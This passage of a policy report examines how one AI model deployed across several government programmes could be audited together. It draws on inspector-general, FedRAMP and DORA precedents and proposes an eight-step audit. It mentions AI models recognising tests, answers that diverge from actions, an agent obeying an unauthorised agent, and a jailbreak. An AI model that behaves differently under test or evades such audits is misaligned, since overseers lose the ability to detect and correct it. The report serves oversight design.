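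Single audits are also slow. A recipient generally has up to nine months after the end of its financial year to submit the results, so a mistake in the first month can take almost 21 months to become public. A supplier that released a new model every three months would have released about seven more by then.

FedRAMP applies the same principle to the security of cloud services. An assessor, usually a private firm paid by the cloud company, examines how the company protects its service. Under a December 2022 law, agencies must presume that this assessment is adequate, but an official at each agency still decides whether to use the service.

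For years, cloud companies complained that they could not find a first agency to sponsor them. The sponsor did much of the work and every later customer benefited, which is a practical example of the free riding in Gailmard's model. In March 2025 FedRAMP began a redesign, called 20x, that removes the need for a sponsor and relies more on automated evidence than on long written documents.

GAO surveyed 24 agencies in 2019 and found that 15 did not always use FedRAMP, including one that used 90 cloud services without a FedRAMP authorisation. The number of FedRAMP authorisations across the 24 agencies had still risen from 390 to 926 in about two years. Reuse had become common, but the central list did not necessarily include every service in use.

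A FedRAMP assessment covers security measures such as encryption, logins and the repair of security flaws, but not whether a model hosted on the service gives good answers. In the invented example, the grid operator could properly reuse the laboratory's security assessment and still get a model that underestimates how quickly insulation decays.

### Three inspectors general, one war

Overseas military operations also involve diplomacy and aid, and a different inspector general oversees each of the three. Congress therefore created the role of lead inspector general in a defence law for 2013. An operation qualifies for a lead only if it lasts more than 60 days. *Title 5* of the U.S. Code requires the chair of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which represents inspectors general across the government, to choose the lead from these three inspectors general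 within 30 days of an operation qualifying.

The lead writes a joint oversight plan, checks the departments' figures on spending and contracts, and publishes a report every quarter. If two of the offices have jurisdiction over a matter, the lead decides which takes charge. If nobody has principal jurisdiction over an alleged crime, the lead can investigate it or ask one of the other two to do so. A cross-programme audit would need a similar rule for dangerous combinations of permissions.

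The lead's authority over other overseers is weaker. An inspector general with relevant work "may" coordinate it with the lead and provide information, as far as practicable. The arrangement ends once annual funding for the operation falls below $100 million.

American forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in Operation Epic Fury, and the chair of CIGIE chose the Defense Department's inspector general, Platte Moring, as lead inspector general 73 days later, on 12 May. The offices did not announce the choice until 3 June, and TV20 Detroit reported that they gave no reason for the delay. In a May letter to the chair, Senator Duckworth's office argued that the law required a designation within 30 days for an operation that lasts, or is expected to last, more than 60 days. The designation was late if the 30 days began with the war, but not if they began after its sixtieth day.

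The first report on the war, the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), appeared in September. It put the Defense Department's costs at $33.4 billion by 29 June, including $22.3 billion for munitions but excluding repairs to infrastructure. It also put the State Department's costs at $113 million by early June and estimated the damage to diplomatic buildings in four countries at $184 million. An auditor confined to one department would not ordinarily have brought these figures together.

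Goldsmith (2026) writes in *Inspectors General Live!* that the report included facts the administration had withheld. Officials had denied that the war was causing a shortage of munitions, but the report cited the Pentagon's own acquisition office on "strategic inventory shortfalls". President Trump called this "mostly fake news". Goldsmith thinks the report came out because Congress required it. In 2019 Trump told the acting Defense Secretary to stop such reports, but the acting inspector general replied that the law required him to publish them, and he kept doing so.

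Moring was more cautious about work that Congress had apparently not required. According to Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, he froze a staff proposal to evaluate how the military chose targets in its strikes on suspected drug boats, because he wanted to consult the department's leaders and feared the review could become highly political. The two cases are not fully comparable, because a review of targeting is harder to publish than a collection of costs and losses. They still suggest that an auditor of military AI would be safer with a legal duty to report than with permission to investigate.

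Joint reporting does not give the inspectors general any information that the departments lack. The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Inherent Resolve* (2026), on the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, describes how American staff check weapons that the United States has supplied to Iraq. The law requires a yearly in-person count of nearly 5,900 especially sensitive items, mostly night-vision devices and Stinger missiles. Since March 2026 the war with Iran has prevented the staff from inspecting these items, so Iraqi forces have counted them instead. The reported compliance rate for most of June was 97.7%, but it depends on counts by the forces that hold the weapons. An agency that can only send test data to an AI vendor and read the vendor's results has much the same problem.

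Secrecy limits who can read the reports, but it doesn't prevent the work. The report on Iraq and Syria has a classified appendix. For another operation, which the Defense Secretary designated in January 2026, even the name is classified, according to the DoW OIG's *Overseas Contingency Operations*. The inspectors general sent that report to the Secretary, the agencies concerned and congressional committees. An audit that included the logistics command could be distributed in the same way, although the grid operator's engineers might not receive it.

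### Five inspectors general and a secret programme

The President's Surveillance Program is a better precedent for secrets that agencies keep from one another. After September 2001, President Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to conduct several new kinds of surveillance, including intercepting certain international communications without a court order. The NSA passed leads to the FBI and the CIA, while Justice Department lawyers assessed whether the programme was legal. The President renewed it about every 45 days.

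Congress ordered a review of the President's Surveillance Program in July 2008, after the programme had ended. The inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence interviewed about 200 people, mostly separately, and read thousands of documents. A year later they published the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). They also gave Congress a classified report, with each office's own findings attached.

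The review found that people had worked on parts of the programme without knowing its overall purpose. At first, the CIA analysts who wrote its threat assessments did not know about the programme or how officials would use their work. The CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph that recommended the surveillance, and recalled that a senior White House official had initially supplied that paragraph. An overseer who examined only the analysts' work might have found an honest assessment of terrorism and missed the problem.

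The Justice Department had relied on one lawyer, John Yoo, for the first legal assessment. Its inspector general concluded that the lack of review contributed to an analysis that was "at a minimum" factually flawed, and that the White House had undermined the department's legal work by controlling access to the programme. More lawyers joined in 2003 and began to find the defects. In March 2004, after senior officials prepared to resign, President Bush changed some activities and ended others. The correction came from officials with access to the programme, five years before the joint report.

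The inspectors general could not compel everyone to talk, and Yoo, former Attorney General John Ashcroft and three other senior officials declined or did not respond. The Justice Department's inspector general therefore could not determine whether Ashcroft had pushed hard for more lawyers to have access. The inspectors general also had difficulty measuring the programme's benefits. The FBI considered it useful, but the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that it generally played a limited role in the bureau's counterterrorism work.

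The public learned much less than Congress did. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, criticised the unclassified report for revealing too little. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) later released part of the full report after a lawsuit by The New York Times, and released further passages in January 2016 (DOJ OIG, 2016). In the meantime, outside experts could not test the reasoning in the classified version, although congressional committees could act on it.

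### Inspectors general since January 2025

The two American joint arrangements depend on the independence of inspectors general, which has weakened. Soon after returning to office in January 2025, President Trump fired 17 of them in one night. The law requires 30 days' notice to Congress and a substantive reason, and the Cato Institute (2026) notes that Trump gave neither. A judge later ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate them. The inspector general of USAID, whose office is one of the three in the lead arrangement, lost the post in February 2025, according to Lawfare.

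By April 2026, 28 of the 72 inspector general posts were vacant. The Senate had confirmed eight replacements, whom Executive Functions describes as unusually political on the whole. The State Department and USAID still had no confirmed inspectors general in August, according to NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*. Acting officials signed the reports on Iran and Iraq for both offices.

The offices are also doing less. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) compared the first half of fiscal year 2026 with 2020–2024 and found that, on average, inspectors general in cabinet departments had published 15% fewer audits and 25% fewer reports on investigations. By May 2026 their offices had on average 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. The report counts don't measure importance, and two departments issued more audits than before. But a short-staffed office is likely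 to put its legally required work first, leaving little capacity for an experiment with AI.

In 2025 OMB moved to cut off funding for CIGIE, the council whose chair appoints the lead (Daily Herald, *Trump administration moves to defund inspector general watchdog group*). CIGIE continued to operate and has designated leads for two operations in 2026. In a July 2026 letter, the House Oversight Committee cited failures that GAO had found in how CIGIE investigates inspectors general's offices. Some of CIGIE's final reports did not reflect the conclusions of the office that had investigated. The committee said it might take this duty away from CIGIE.

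Not all inspectors general have become compliant. Executive Functions points to vigorous investigations of the heads of the Homeland Security and Labor departments in 2026. It also credits a 2022 law that restricts whom a president can install as an acting inspector general, since the administration seems to have followed it. As a result, career officials run most vacant offices. They may be more independent than a confirmed loyalist, but they have less standing to confront a department.

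### An overseer for the supplier

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets financial regulators examine critical technology suppliers directly. Three EU authorities, responsible for banking, insurance and securities markets, designate a technology company as critical if many important financial firms depend on it and could not easily replace it. One of the three then becomes the company's lead overseer. The overseer's examination team includes staff from national supervisors.

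The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. All four belong to corporate groups that have agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, although a bank may use their models through a listed cloud company.

A lead overseer can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises. If the company refuses, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. The company also pays fees for its own supervision, so no bank or government has to fund it.

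The overseer's recommendations are less binding than its demands for information. The company has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not, and the overseer cannot fine it for refusing. National supervisors can, as a last resort, tell banks to suspend or end their use of the service. That is a strong power in principle, but the more the banks depend on the company, the more a suspension would harm them. An orderly exit can also take months; the Pentagon, for example, gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

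DORA has a short record, since 2026 was the first full year after the designations. It is also narrower than a cross-programme audit, because its overseers look mainly at whether a supplier's failure or security breach could disrupt finance. They do not examine how a model's answers affect a power grid, and their duty of professional secrecy does not give them clearance to read a military fuel plan.

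### When each overseer sees one side

Intelligence overseers have long dealt with cooperation that extends beyond their jurisdiction. In 2018 the oversight bodies of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland published a joint statement, *Strengthening oversight of international data exchange between intelligence and security services*. Each had examined how its own country's services exchanged information about suspected foreign terrorist fighters. They could compare methods and legal rules, but secrecy laws prevented them from comparing their findings.

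A Dutch overseer in this position can check whether the Dutch service was entitled to send a name to Denmark, but not what the Danish service then did with it. The Danish overseer can check how the name was used but may be unable to tell how reliable the original information was. The five bodies warned that this could leave a gap in oversight, and proposed less secrecy between overseers about data their services had already exchanged.

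The case of Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, shows the harm that can result. In 2002 American officials detained him at a New York airport and sent him to Syria, where he was imprisoned for about a year and tortured. A Canadian public inquiry found in 2006 that Canadian police had given the Americans inaccurate information about him, which very likely contributed to their decision. The United States, Jordan and Syria declined to take part, so the inquiry could establish in detail only what Canadian officials had done.

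The inquiry also found that Canada's review bodies could not easily follow a case from one agency to another. In 2019 Canada created the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which can examine national security work in any federal department and see nearly all the relevant documents. This largely solved the problem within Canada, but it gave the agency no right to foreign records.

The laboratory, the grid operator and the logistics command in the invented example resemble the Canadian agencies in that one legislature could give one auditor access to all three. An allied country's use of the same model would be harder to include in the audit. If the supplier served both countries' armed forces, each national auditor could see half of a pattern, and only the supplier might be able to see all of it.

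### What carries over to a model that keeps changing

A legal trigger for audits would also work well for AI, but it shouldn't be based on spending. Some models cost a federal agency less than a dollar, so a heavily used one might never reach the Single Audit Act's spending threshold. DORA's test, which considers how many institutions depend on a supplier and how easily they could replace it, fits AI better. It would still have to consider what the model is allowed to do, because a drafting assistant used in 20 offices may matter less than a scheduler used in two.

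The right to see working papers is also useful, perhaps more so than for financial audits. The laboratory's tests may not all apply to the grid operator's use of the model, but an operator that can read the test cases and results can judge which ones do. FedRAMP's presumption that an assessment is adequate is riskier for a model's behaviour than for the access controls around it.

Audit conclusions also go out of date. Suppose each update to a model has a 5% chance of invalidating a finding, such as one that the model never reveals depot locations. After 12 updates, the chance that the finding still holds is 0.95¹², or about 54%. The 5% is invented, but any fixed rate makes a yearly certificate less reliable as updates accumulate.

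FedRAMP comes closest to dealing with this, because cloud companies must keep supplying security evidence after approval. Rules it introduced in 2025 sort changes by size. Companies can make routine changes without notice, but must report larger ones and announce the most far-reaching in advance. However, the size of a change to an AI service may not predict its effect. A new version of the model could plan the grid operator's repairs quite differently while leaving every security control in place.

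Past versions of an AI system are harder to examine than past accounts. An auditor can reread a ledger years later, and in 2009 the inspectors general reconstructed a hospital confrontation from notes officials had made five years earlier. But a supplier may have withdrawn the model that made a disputed decision. Even if it kept the weights, the auditor would also need the instructions, memory and data the instance had at the time. Questioning a new instance would be a poor substitute, because a model's answers may not match its actions, as AISI found with Mythos 5.

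Most of these examiners can only recommend a repair, and if a recommendation takes six months, the model it concerns may no longer be in use. DORA's last resort is an order to the customers, which could work faster because each programme can stop using a version before the supplier has built a better one. The logistics command, for example, might have to plan fuel deliveries by hand until the new version arrived.

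## What would a cross-programme audit examine, and who could carry it out?

A cross-programme audit would examine all the uses of one AI system together. It would cover where the system runs, what each institution allows it to do, what it has done and who can stop it. No American body now has the access, technical skill and independence to do this alone. The most workable arrangement would probably put GAO in charge, with inspectors general collecting evidence inside secret programmes and the Commerce Department's AI testers examining the model.

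### An audit in eight steps

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) noted in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* that no formal framework for auditing AI agents was well established. The table sets out one possible audit procedure.

| Step | Evidence needed | Main obstacle | Workable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every deployment | Agency inventories; customer accounts at the supplier and cloud companies | Inventories omit model versions and defence uses | Match both kinds of record in a secure setting |
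| Record each mandate and the responsible official | Approval documents; the agent's current instructions | Instructions drift from what the official approved | The official signs the instructions, and signs again when they change |
| Map permissions and search for dangerous combinations | Account settings, tools and shared logins | Too many combinations | Work backwards from the outcomes the institutions most fear |
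| Join activity logs | Time, instance, action, object and requester | Secrecy; missing or incompatible logs | Bring the less secret logs to the most secret programme |
| Test whether behaviour is consistent | Results of the same test in each programme | Classified systems; models that recognise tests | Each programme runs the test and releases only scores |
| Review updates before they reach every programme | Version history; test results before and after | Trade secrets; urgent security fixes | Repeat a fixed test and install in stages, with a fast route for urgent fixes |
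| Share incident reports | Model version, permission used and what happened | Secrecy, privacy rules and embarrassment | Separate what the model did from the details of the mission |
| Name who can stop the system everywhere | Legal powers, technical controls and backup plans | Each institution controls only its own use | Give one official a range of powers, and rehearse them |

### Listing the uses and their mandates

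Comparing agencies' records with the supplier's would show roughly how many uses are missing from both. Suppose agencies report 40 uses of a model and the supplier's accounts show 50, with 30 on both lists. The agencies have reported 30 of the supplier's 50, or 60%. If they reported other uses at the same rate, their 40 are 60% of a total of about 67. The two lists together contain 60, so about seven uses are on neither. The true number is probably higher, because a use that is secret or bought through an intermediary could easily be missing from both lists.

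Records of military uses may improve. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave officials 90 days to write a policy for AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. Those requirements were to match OMB's civilian rules where appropriate, which could let an auditor compare the grid scheduler and the supply planner on similar terms. The memorandum also increases the need for a complete list, because it orders defence, energy and intelligence officials to set up joint exchanges of AI data and models across several secure networks.

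A written mandate may not match what happens in practice. Suppose the grid operator's approval requires an engineer to decide on every schedule, but the logs show that the engineer accepted 998 of the last 1,000 proposals, most within ten seconds. The agent is then effectively making the decisions. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests monitoring how often officials overrule an AI system and whether they approve its advice faster than they could have checked it.

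The auditor would then map permissions across all three programmes, including pairs of permissions that together let an agent read secrets in one programme and act in another. The map should also cover the supplier's engineers and the platform's administrators, whose accounts may have access to several programmes.

### What joined logs could reveal

Secrecy makes it hard to combine logs, mostly because secret logs cannot leave the programme that holds them. The logistics command cannot send its fuel movement records to the grid operator, but the grid operator can send its outage records to a secure room at the command. Auditors with security clearances could compare the logs there and take out only their conclusions. Someone outside the command should settle disputes about what may leave the room, because the command could otherwise suppress an embarrassing finding.

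Suppose the logs cover 52 weeks, and the command moved large amounts of fuel in 12 of them. In 14 of the 52 weeks, the grid operator withdrew a planned outage near a fuel depot after publishing it. The command moved large amounts of fuel in 10 of those 14 weeks.

The chance of a fuel movement is 12 in 52 (23%) in an average week, but 10 in 14 (71%) in a week with a withdrawn outage and 2 in 38 (5%) in a week without one. Anyone who followed the public notices could therefore make a good guess at when the military was moving fuel.

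No programme's own review would produce this finding. The grid operator's reviewer would see that 14 outages were withdrawn, each after a proper request from a customer. The command's reviewer would see 12 successful movements and a supply agent that never disclosed any of them. The laboratory has neither set of records.

The pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If withdrawals and movements were unrelated, 10 or more would fall in the same weeks in only about one audit in 290,000. An auditor who compared many kinds of action would find some matches by chance, but even 1,000 comparisons would be unlikely to produce one this strong.

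The institutions would need to keep their logs for a year or more, because three months of logs would produce too many false leads. Suppose the command moved fuel in three of 13 weeks and the operator withdrew outages in four. All three movements would fall in the same weeks as withdrawals 1.4% of the time by chance, so 1,000 similar comparisons would produce about 14 false leads. Without the longer logs, an auditor might still reconstruct this comparison from old outage notices and delivery records.

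The match would not prove that the agents had coordinated. The auditor would have to trace the requests, and might find that the supply agent had simply asked for reliable power before each movement. The operator could stop the leak by publishing only final schedules, but its customers would get less warning. Its engineers would need to know the new rule but not the reason for it.

Joined logs would also let the auditor add up signals split among the programmes, as long as all three counted the same events.

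### Testing behaviour and reviewing updates

The auditor would test consistency by giving all three deployments the same cases. Some answers should differ because the deployments have different instructions, so the cases should cover behaviour that ought to be the same everywhere, such as refusing a request from someone without authority. The command's staff could run the test on their classified network while a cleared auditor watched, and then release only the scores.

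The number of cases limits what the test can find. With 300 cases, a fault that appears in 1% of cases has a 95% chance of showing up at least once. A fault that appears once in 1,000 cases has only a 26% chance. Because models can sometimes recognise a test, the auditor should also include disguised versions of past tasks and compare the answers with the agent's logged actions.

Identical answers are not always reassuring, because all three deployments may make the same error. The auditor would need measurements of real transformers to check forecasts of how long a transformer will last.

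A fixed set of cases also helps with reviewing updates. Caputo proposes extra scrutiny for a "material model change", one that significantly affects a system's decisions, its reasoning or the people subject to it. Agencies would set thresholds in advance. For example, a new version that changed more than 2% of the grid operator's test schedules might need a full review, while the operator could install a version with smaller effects after a brief check.

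Under NSPM-11, national security agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. The command could therefore hold back an update until the auditor had tested it. The laboratory and the grid operator might need similar terms in their contracts.

The supplier may claim that its training data or test results are trade secrets. Caputo recommends that agencies write audit rights into contracts and state what information is unavailable and why. In a lawsuit, a court could order the company to show the material confidentially to the judge and the challengers' experts. An auditor could similarly read the documents under a confidentiality agreement and publish only conclusions.

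### Sharing incidents and stopping the system

Even unclassified programmes can have trouble warning one another. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that privacy policy can prohibit sharing information with other agencies, and that this can prevent effective collaboration on the risks of generative AI (Harris, 2025, *Veterans Affairs*, testimony to Congress).

A two-part incident report would reduce this problem. The shared part might include the model version and the fact that it accepted a maintenance request from an unauthorised agent. The restricted part would identify the agents, the substation and the date. The laboratory could then check its own system without learning anything about the grid.

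The government has a possible model for such reporting. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several departments to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. However, an agent's misuse of a valid permission may not reveal a software flaw, so the clearinghouse might not cover it.

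Programmes may also hide incidents if they expect punishment. Some German officials told Schmitz and colleagues in interviews that they censored themselves or reduced a project's scope before involving compliance staff. If every report led to a suspension, the grid operator's engineers would have a similar reason to stay silent.

The last step is to decide who can stop the system everywhere. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the June 2026 order withdrawing two of Anthropic's models took effect worldwide. Transformer reported that the order was apparently prompted by Amazon reporting a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards, rather than by formal testing or agreed thresholds. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, export regulations are a strained legal basis for the order.

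An order to the supplier might not stop copies that an institution runs on its own computers. NSPM-11 also directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the forces depend on. This would protect the command from losing its planner in a war, but it means the supplier cannot provide an emergency stop for all three programmes. Within the government, each institution can stop only its own deployment.

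One official could have authority over all three, with less drastic options than a shutdown, such as withdrawing a single permission, returning to an older version or requiring a person to approve every action. Congress may have to create that authority. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, suggests that the President may need a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

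### What existing proposals would add

Caputo's main proposal is a Model and System Dossier, a file that an agency would keep on each AI system it relies on to make rules or decide individual cases. The dossier would cover the system's role, data, tests, monitoring and changes, the officials responsible, and any limits the supplier places on disclosure. Dossiers for riskier systems would need more detail.

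Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had kept a proper dossier and obtained independent verification. A challenger could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as bias that the tests had missed. Because each agency would itself benefit from an audit, it would be less tempted to wait for another agency to pay for one.

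The dossier would supply much of the evidence for a cross-programme audit, especially since Caputo wants a consistent format across the government. But none of the three systems in the invented example makes rules or decides individual cases, so the dossier requirement might not apply to any of them. Caputo's list also omits other agencies that use the same model and the permissions an agent holds, though both would be easy to add.

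Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six officials from six German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal) about how public bodies currently oversee digital projects. Separate units handled matters such as data protection and cybersecurity. They typically became involved when a project started, used new data or added a feature, and they could veto the project. Oversight generally did not continue after approval. Only one official described an AI-specific governance body with formal authority.

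Schmitz and colleagues say that agents make this arrangement harder to sustain because they act too often for a separate unit to consider each event and their work crosses departmental boundaries. Schmitz and colleagues recommend central coordination, with daily oversight by the staff who use the agents. In the invented example, the grid operator's engineers would watch their own agent and send standard records to a central audit team.

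The study is small, and all six officials had taken an AI course that the first author coordinated. Its findings may not apply outside Germany, but they fit GAO's finding that some Pentagon components had trouble when the council that connected them stopped meeting.

GAO's own 2021 accountability framework is more detailed and ready to use. GAO developed it after a forum with experts from government, industry and non-profit organisations. It contains 31 practices: nine on governance, eight on data, nine on performance and five on monitoring. For example, agencies should document a system's components and assess how its data streams depend on one another.

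The framework's governance practices apply to a single organisation or a single system. But its performance practices distinguish testing each component from testing whether the components work well as a whole. An auditor could treat the three deployments as components of one larger system. Under the practice on data streams, the auditor would then ask how the command's requests affect the operator's public notices.

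### Who could carry out the audit?

| Candidate | Access | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Legal right to agency records, but disputed for intelligence | Strong in auditing; would need more AI specialists | High: works for Congress |
| Joint team of inspectors general | Good within each agency, including secret programmes | Knows the programmes; short of staff | Weaker since the 2025 firings |
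| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with its interagency group | Models, by agreement with developers | Strong in testing models | Limited: part of the executive branch |
| Congressional committees | Can demand documents and testimony, usually within one subject | Few technical staff | Outside the executive branch, but partisan |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the agency or developer allows | Strong in some groups | Outside government, but may depend on developers for access |

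GAO's main advantage is its access to records. Under *31 USC 716*, every agency must give the head of GAO the information GAO requires about the agency's duties, activities and finances. If an agency does not provide a record within a reasonable time, GAO can send a written request, and the head of the agency has 20 days to respond. This right covers agency records, so an auditor might need contract terms or another law to see the supplier's records.

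GAO has less power over intelligence agencies. Under a 2011 directive, these agencies are to cooperate generally with GAO and provide information to auditors with suitable clearances, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO*. But McClanahan, in testimony for a House appropriations subcommittee, called the directive's interpretation of GAO's authority "severely restrictive". A similar Defense Department directive states that GAO may be unable to compel access to foreign intelligence, but that officials should not automatically refuse every request, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Should Not “Categorically” Deny GAO Access to Intelligence*.

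These limits might not matter much in the invented example. To find the leak, GAO would need the dates of the fuel movements but not the intelligence that prompted them. If the command refused to release even the dates, its inspector general could make the comparison. The joint surveillance review of 2009 shows that inspectors general can combine evidence from several secret programmes, though their offices now have fewer staff and many vacancies.

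The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, has the most relevant technical experience. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed so that it can test what they are capable of. That month it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that also allow testing in classified settings and after release.

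Testing a model, even after release, is different from auditing an agency's use of it. CAISI could measure how well the model estimates the life of a transformer, but its agreements with developers would not let it inspect the grid operator's logs or the supply agent's permissions.

CAISI's interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce, could help obtain those records. It began in November 2024 with members from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and ten national laboratories. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. These agencies know a great deal about the programmes that use AI, but they run many of them. CAISI is also the AI industry's main contact in the government and relies on developers'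 cooperation.

Congressional committees are better placed to order an audit than to carry one out. Caputo argues that members have too little time, and committees have too few specialist staff, to match the agencies' knowledge. AI tools could help staff search long records, but could not make members want to oversee an agency. Responsibility is also divided, because the committees that oversee science, energy and the armed forces would each see only one part of the invented example.

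Outside evaluators could check the official auditors' work. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. How useful such an audit is depends heavily on the evaluators' access, as the experiment with a hidden objective showed. Outside evaluators would also need clearances to examine the supply planner.

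Caputo recommends combining auditors inside each agency, external government auditors and central review of the most important systems. OMB could host the central review, but it is also pressing agencies to adopt AI faster, so GAO would be a more independent leader. CAISI could test the model for GAO, and the inspectors general could check that each agency had supplied complete logs. Such a team would still need a legal duty to report, more technical staff and an agreed way to use secret records.

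### The 2026 access framework and the Super Intelligence Force

The June executive order called for a different kind of review, a classified process to measure the hacking abilities of AI models, with the NSA's director deciding which count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licensing system.

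The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but did not disclose the document, the test metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, describes the system as licensing in practice. OpenAI, for example, reportedly received the government's approval for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July.

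The order does not provide for examining systems that agencies already use, although the unpublished framework could. The government can test a new model's abilities before release, but not the instructions, permissions and data that agencies will later give it. A hacking test would also have missed the leak through the outage notices, because neither agent needed to hack anything.

On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, after meeting the leaders of the largest American AI companies (CBS News). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

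This consultation would not itself examine AI systems in use. Clayton may be able to see intelligence records that GAO cannot, but also oversees agencies that use AI and so would not be an independent auditor of their programmes. The task force could learn about some problems from infrastructure operators, but the grid operator in the invented example would not know that its outage notices were revealing fuel movements.

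## Is separating programmes better than auditing them together?

Separating programmes is better than auditing them together when they have little use for each other's data, or when a leak between them would do irreversible harm. Auditing them together is better when they gain a lot from sharing. Separation also doesn't address faults in a model that all the programmes use. A government could instead have one central authority approve every use of AI, or leave each institution to oversee its own.

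### Four policies compared

Under strict separation, programmes share no memory, credentials or networks. Under central approval, one office must approve each use before it starts. Under a cross-programme audit, programmes can share these resources, and auditors periodically examine the programmes together. If each institution oversees only its own use, as is roughly the case in the United States now, nobody is responsible for what happens between institutions.

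| | Capability pooling | Correlated failure | Cross-programme coordination | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict separation | Strong protection, except through staff and model updates | None if the programmes keep the same model | Blocks direct contact, though copies may still act alike | High: lost benefits and duplicated work |
| Central approval | Good if the office studies combinations as well as single uses | Mixed: it can stagger updates, but its own mistakes reach everyone | Limited: it decides before the agents act | High: long queues |
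| Cross-programme audit | Partial: it may find a dangerous combination months late | Partial: it can find shared faults and missing backups | Best chance of detection, through joined logs | Moderate: staff, record-keeping and secure rooms |
| Each institution alone | Little | Little, unless institutions happen to choose different models | Little | Lowest |

These are judgements about how each policy would work, not measured results.

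Separation takes effect before anything goes wrong, but it is incomplete. It would not have stopped the leak through the outage notices if a logistics officer could still telephone the grid operator and ask for reliable power on Thursday. Separated programmes are also less likely to warn one another. If the laboratory found that the model underestimates insulation decay, the other two institutions might keep using the faulty forecasts.

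A government could go further and give the armed forces models of their own. In a Brennan Center report, *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) ask Congress to set up a commission to study the risks of using the same models for commercial and military purposes, and whether military-only models would reduce those risks. Such models might share fewer faults with civilian ones, but fewer people would use them and report problems.

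Central approval is difficult because there are too many agents to review individually. Defense Department staff built more than 103,000 on GenAI.mil in under five weeks. One reviewer spending an hour on each and working 1,800 hours a year would need about 57 years to review them all. A central office would therefore have to approve broad categories of use, and it would miss many of the details that make a combination dangerous.

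A central decision can also impose the same disruption on every programme. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Defense Department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers more than six months after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A bipartisan group of former officials has asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling against Anthropic, warning that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026).

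Unlike central approval, an audit can examine how systems behave together in practice. Toh and Ayoub describe a Navy exercise off California in which crews struggled to control drone boats from one company that ran another company's software. The Navy paused operations for safety, and the software company said it later fixed the problem. The mismatch occurred within one military project, so it is only indirect evidence about separate programmes. But it supports testing connected systems together, even if each has passed its own tests.

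### The case for sharing

Some of the expected benefits are possible only if programmes share data. The Genesis project on chronic disease, for instance, depends on linking one agency's patient studies with another's records of chemical exposure. Toh and Ayoub, who criticise how the military adopts AI, accept that the technology may help to forecast repairs and organise supply lines. Both tasks need records from many units.

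Restrictions also slow staff down. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the lack of connections between GenAI.mil and other software, including email. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and a home computer holds no military secrets, but an agent does need access to an inbox to sort email.

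Shared records may even help auditors, because records are easier to compare when every programme keeps them in the same form. In January 2026 the Defense Department decided to rebuild its data system, Advana, around a common War Data Platform. AFACPO's *January 9 memoranda set new direction for innovation data and artificial intelligence* (2026), from an Air Force acquisition office, gives better auditability as one of the aims, alongside faster decisions.

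The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), issued on the same day, makes the clearest argument for speed. In it, Defense Secretary Hegseth describes military AI as a race. He tells the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend.

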